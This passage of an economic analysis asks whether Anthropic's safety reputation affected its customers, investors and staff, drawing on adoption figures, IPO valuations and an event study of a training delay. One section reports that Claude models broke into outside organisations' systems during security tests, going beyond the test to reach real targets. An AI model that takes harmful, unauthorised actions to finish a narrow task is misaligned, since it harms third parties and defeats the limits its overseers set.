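Anthropic's sales showed no sign of a penalty. The company gained customers faster in the two months after the revision than in the two months before. Its share of first-time buyers' spending did not fall, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

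However, the Pentagon dispute may have hidden a loss of customers over the revision. The dispute peaked three days after the revision and made Anthropic look willing to make large sacrifices for its principles. In January, about 4% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp were leaving each month. If that rate had doubled in March because of the revision, Anthropic would have lost about one extra percentage point of Ramp's firms, which could easily have gone unnoticed in a month when it gained 6.3 points.

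Even a smaller loss could have mattered. In the worked example, the developer would keep a promise that cost $1 billion a year if breaking it meant forfeiting a premium worth 1.2% of revenue. At a 40% margin, forfeiting that much would mean losing about 3% of its customers for good. At Anthropic's February level, that is 0.7% of Ramp's firms. Ramp's figures rule out a mass departure of customers over the revision, but not a loss of that size.

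#### The break-ins

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told in these tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

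Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across these tests and found a fourth incident, a January break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have remained unnoticed if Anthropic had not been preparing for an outside review.

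A separate case came to light on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration error could not explain its behaviour.

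How seriously customers should have taken the break-ins depends on the cause. A partner's faulty test setup has little to do with the product a customer buys, whereas a model's tendency to do harm to finish a task could appear in the customer's own systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from this, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

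This time Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards, but its monthly gains had already shrunk to 1.1 points by July, and the quality and price of OpenAI's models are a more likely cause.

Attributing the whole slowdown after July to the break-ins gives a deliberately high estimate of their effect. If Anthropic had kept gaining 1.1 points a month, 45.7% of Ramp's firms would have paid it in September instead of 43.7%, so it lost about 4% of its potential customers. For the developer in the worked example, with revenue of $68 billion and a 40% margin, losing 4% of customers for good would cost about $1.1 billion a year. With a 25% chance of exposure, that loss is enough to make a promise that costs $1 billion a year worth keeping, but far too small for one that costs 10% of revenue.

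The true effect was probably much smaller. Anthropic's gain in Ramp's count returned to 1.1 points in October, which would be surprising if customers had permanently lost trust in it. Anthropic also led OpenAI in spending by about as much in Menlo Ventures' September survey as in Ramp's July records.

### Why customers may not have reacted

Better disclosure and more evaluators could make safety reputation affect customers' choices if customers did not know about the lapses, but would change little if they knew and did not care.

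Small firms may be unaware of a safety lapse, as few of them read a developer's safety policy, but ignorance is a poor explanation for how large firms behave. In August, the biggest American banks were helping Anthropic design the new system for storing Fable's records. Their heads of security are unlikely to have missed the news that Claude had broken into other organisations' computers. The banks kept working on the system, which Anthropic announced on 1 September, a month after it first disclosed the break-ins. However, this group would not include customers who had left because of the break-ins.

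Those banks may have judged the break-ins minor. The models they used had safeguards that the tested ones lacked, nobody had attacked the banks, and Anthropic had reported the original incidents itself. If customers had left because of a voluntary disclosure, every developer would have had a reason to hide its next incident. Staying with a company that admits its mistakes can be a sensible way to reward honesty, although it leaves the mistakes unpunished. This defence is weaker for the policy revision, which was a deliberate choice.

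Customers' response to the data-storage rule is the best evidence that many of them cared less about restraint. That summer, many companies refused to use Anthropic's strongest models because of a rule about storing their data, and Anthropic gave way within three months. No comparable group of customers is known to have demanded the old pledge back or refused to buy until Anthropic had dealt with the break-ins. The comparison is imperfect, because some companies were legally unable to accept the storage rule, while no law stopped them from buying from a developer that had weakened a pledge. Still, the difference is consistent with customers reacting more strongly to harm to themselves than to harm to others.

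Even customers who objected strongly to the revision could have stayed with Anthropic, because they had few better alternatives. Its main rivals had weakened similar pledges and had lower safety grades.

Customers may be reacting slowly to the break-ins. If companies reconsider a fifth of their AI spending every six months, they had reconsidered only about 11% of it by the end of October. Even if a tenth of that money had left Anthropic in protest, Anthropic would have lost only about 1% of its sales, too little to detect in the available figures. A slow reaction to the policy revision is less plausible. On the same assumption, companies had reconsidered about a quarter of their spending in the eight months after February. First-time buyers, who had no old system to replace, were also choosing Anthropic more often than before within weeks of the revision.

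## Whether investors and staff pay for a safety reputation

A safety reputation could benefit a developer financially even if customers ignored it. Investors who admire the developer's caution might supply capital on better terms, and engineers might accept lower pay or stay longer.

### From mission to growth

Anthropic's earliest backers had reasons besides profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led its first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, also invested. Investors who want a careful developer to exist may accept a lower expected return, which is a safety premium. Its size is unknown because nobody can say what terms the founders would have got without a safety mission. They had just left OpenAI, so investors seeking only profit also had reasons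 to fund them.

The first round mattered because Anthropic had nothing to sell yet, but it was less than a thousandth of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026.

Much of the later money came from companies that do business with Anthropic. Amazon owns nearly 15% of it and Google about 14%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), and both sell it computing power. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says the big cloud companies are "essentially financing their customer". They would have reason to finance any fast-growing developer.

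Anthropic may well need to raise more money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the listing, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. A developer that expects to ask investors for money again has some reason to protect its reputation with them.

### What belief in the mission does for staff

Thompson argues that safety benefits Anthropic internally, because the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. He sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, since it called Mythos too dangerous to release and then sold a version of it two months later. When the government restricted that version, Anthropic fought the order. He finds these actions understandable for a business whose lead could soon disappear, but considers Anthropic's justification for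 them unique.

The belief that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead could help that developer keep its staff. An engineer who holds this belief can work on a stronger model there with a clear conscience, but at another company might refuse the work, leave or ask for more money. If most of the staff share the belief, management can make hard commercial choices without losing them.

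But staff who think Anthropic's success is good for safety may also accept a weaker pledge if it helps the company succeed. That belief can justify almost any commercial choice, so it does little to prevent bad ones. The mission would then be worth a lot to Anthropic even if it didn't make the company keep any particular promise.

Staff who do care about a promise are better placed than customers to enforce it, because they can see what happens inside the company. Suppose 4,000 employees each accept $100,000 a year less than a rival would pay because they believe their employer is careful. That saves the developer $400 million a year. Suppose also that staff have a 50% chance each year of discovering a broken promise, and would all then permanently demand what a rival would pay. At the 20% discount rate used in the earlier worked example, the threat of losing those savings is just enough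 to make the developer keep a promise that costs it $1 billion a year. If customers had only a 5% chance of finding out, the developer would have to stand to lose $4 billion a year from them for the threat to have the same effect.

Anthropic leads slightly in the best-known figures on retention. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had a two-year retention rate of 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Safety may be part of the reason, but the two-point lead over DeepMind is small, and Anthropic was also growing fast and its shares were rising in value. The figures do not include pay, so they do not show whether anyone accepted a lower salary. They also predate the lapses of 2026.

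Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that the values of employees and leaders might lead a company to do more safety research than it would for commercial reasons alone. They left these values out of their analysis, partly because companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grew.

Anthropic's staff now have a lot of money at stake. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, Dina reports. Someone who still holds $10 million in shares loses $1 million if the price falls by 10%, which is ten years' worth of the pay cut in the example above. That possible loss is a reason to keep quiet about a safety lapse, but an employee who has sold some shares can afford to resign.

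*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. It also reports that several prominent safety researchers have turned against the company in recent months, some of them because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. A safety reputation should matter most to people like Coxon and these researchers, but there are too few cases to show that Anthropic finds it harder to hire or keep staff.

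### The stock market listing

Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the shares closed up 17% that day while other AI stocks fell.

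Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that shares sold after the listing brought the total to $119.5 billion. If Anthropic's safety reputation had raised the share price by 5%, it would have accounted for $5.7 billion of that total.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The shares opened 34% higher, compared with the 27% rise that informal markets had implied. The statement had no visible effect on the opening price, though investors may already have known the critics' views.

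The first-day gain is not a sign of a safety premium either, because such gains mostly measure how far the company and its banks set the price below what buyers would pay. Constantin notes that SpaceX, which owns the developer with the weakest safety reputation of the large American sellers, closed its own first day in June up 19%. SpaceX is a poor match for Anthropic, though, because it also has a rocket business.

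#### Value and revenue compared with OpenAI's

OpenAI is a closer match. It has no listed shares, but it was raising money in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table divides each company's value by four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's value is based on an assumed share count of about 18 billion, the number implied by its $2 trillion valuation at the opening.

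| Company | Date of price | Value | Yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offer price, 18 November | $1.49 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic | Closing price, 30 November | $1.91 trillion | $68 billion | 28 |
| OpenAI | Funding round, November | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |

Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for each dollar of OpenAI's, the opposite of what a safety premium would produce. Differences in accounting explain a little of the gap. If Anthropic counted cloud sales as OpenAI does, its revenue would be about 6 to 10% lower and its price-to-revenue ratio at the offer price would be 23 or 24.

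Profits make the gap more surprising, because investors would normally pay more for a dollar of revenue from the company with the better margin. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, and its adjusted operating margin was −109%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Mowshowitz cites 11% for Anthropic.

Expected growth matters much more than accounting. Suppose investors agree that any AI developer will be worth ten times its revenue in two years, and ignore interest for simplicity. A developer whose revenue doubles every year will have four times today's revenue by then, so it is worth 40 times today's revenue. One that grows by 50% a year is worth only 22.5 times its revenue, though neither has a safety premium. A small mistake about expected growth can also make a premium seem to exist or hide a real one. If investors expect 105% growth and a researcher assumes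 100%, the developer appears to have a premium of about 5%.

Nobody can measure investors' expectations that precisely, and past growth is an unreliable guide to them. Judged by growth over a year, Anthropic should have the higher ratio, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, compared with 2.6 times for OpenAI in the third quarter. An investor who gave more weight to the latest trend would give OpenAI the higher ratio, because Anthropic's quarterly growth had just dropped from 144% to 47% while OpenAI's had risen to nearly 50%.

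By the end of September, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, 金融界 reports. That lowers its ratio to 25, close to Anthropic's adjusted figure at the offer price. The comparison therefore gives no sign of a large safety premium, but it could easily miss a premium or discount of a few per cent.

### What safety may cost shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its commitment to safety could cost them money. Caution might slow improvements in its models while less careful rivals go ahead. Its positions could provoke political retaliation, as its limits on military use already had. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors do not have to maximise profit. Shareholders who disagree have little power to replace them, since the founders expect to keep control through a special class of shares.

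Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in but would not otherwise slow down on its own, because slowing down would achieve little unless the whole industry did it. He also says the core of the business plan is to have AI build its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors who believed the prospectus had reason to expect only modest sacrifices, so they had little reason to demand a large discount.

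Analysts mention safety as both an asset and a constraint. Rolfes told Morningstar that safety was central to Anthropic's brand and that a model going wrong could damage companies' trust in Anthropic. He also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what the company could earn from its best models. But he said lasting revenue, wider margins, loyal users and free cash flow would justify a $2 trillion valuation. Safety could affect any of these, but he did not value it separately.

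The published valuations are too far apart to reveal a premium for a safety reputation. The investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share, which implies a value of about $2.7 trillion. The research firm New Constructs had said in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion. The first figure is nearly 19 times the second, so differences in the analysts' views on growth and profit would outweigh any disagreement about what caution is worth.

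### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment first. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, and said it might extend the delay if progress was too slow.

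The decision went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus had suggested, so it probably surprised some investors. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened and 15.9% over the day, closing at $106.45.

#### The reaction compared with the market

An event study estimates how much of such a rise the news caused. It subtracts the return that the share would probably have earned anyway, and what remains is the abnormal return:

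**abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).**

Here *α* is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and *β* is how strongly the share responds to the market. Researchers normally estimate both from months of earlier trading, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days.

The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose 1.45% on 30 November. If *α* is zero, Anthropic's abnormal return was 14.4% with a *β* of 1 and 13.0% with a *β* of 2. *β* may have been higher still, because Anthropic had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day while the Nasdaq rose about 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). If Anthropic had responded to the market in the same proportion on 30 November, it would have gained 6.9% without any news, leaving an abnormal return of 9.0%.

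The table compares Anthropic's shares with others that day. The figures come from AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) and 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026).

| Share or index | Business | Change on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI models | +15.9% |
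| Alphabet | Owner of Google | +7.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | +1.4% |
| Broadcom | AI chips | +3.8% |
| Micron | Memory chips | +6.7% |
| Cloudflare | Internet security | +11.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +10.1% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +8.3% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | +0.65% |

Anthropic rose more than any of them. Alphabet is the most similar business in the table, but it had good news of its own, because the investment bank Jefferies had ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best available.

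#### Other reasons for the rise

The movement in cybersecurity shares suggests a different cause for some of Anthropic's rise. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. 정 notes that Reuters then reported a weakness Anthropic had found in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Such a discovery could increase demand for security products, and investors would also have learned from it that Anthropic's models were even stronger than they had thought.

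Bargain hunting may also have contributed to the rise. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). 정 credits the rise partly to buyers returning after that fall and partly to greater trust in the company following the safety measures, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

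The announcement of the delay also included Amodei's call for new laws on the most advanced AI, which some investors may have hoped would slow Anthropic's rivals as well. Others may have concluded that a model needing such precautions must be very capable.

Greater safety is unlikely to explain the whole rise. For it to do so, investors would have had to believe that the announcement greatly reduced Anthropic's chance of ruin, for example from 20% to about 8%. Six weeks of extra preparation could hardly have persuaded them of that.

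#### What one event can show

The delay was also a weak test of whether investors would punish caution, because it cost Anthropic little in the short run. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it left the models already on sale unchanged. If the next model would add $20 billion a year to profit, receiving that money six weeks late would cost about $2.3 billion, or 0.14% of Anthropic's value before the announcement. Even investors who cared nothing for safety would have had no reason to mark the shares down noticeably.

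They would have had a reason if they thought that six weeks could be long enough for Anthropic to lose its place among the leading developers. The rise is evidence that this fear was not widespread, though good news about encryption could have offset a moderate fall.

The shares were also too volatile for one day's movement to be strong evidence. They had dropped by more than 10% on their second day and risen by 11% on the trading day before the announcement. If the standard deviation of their ordinary daily movements was 10%, they would move by 14% or more, up or down, on about 15% of days without any special news. They later reached $123.18 on 3 December, amid more news about encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

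With movements that large, a researcher would need nearly 200 similar announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average safety effect of 2%. If the standard deviation of the share movements fell to 3%, about 18 would be enough.
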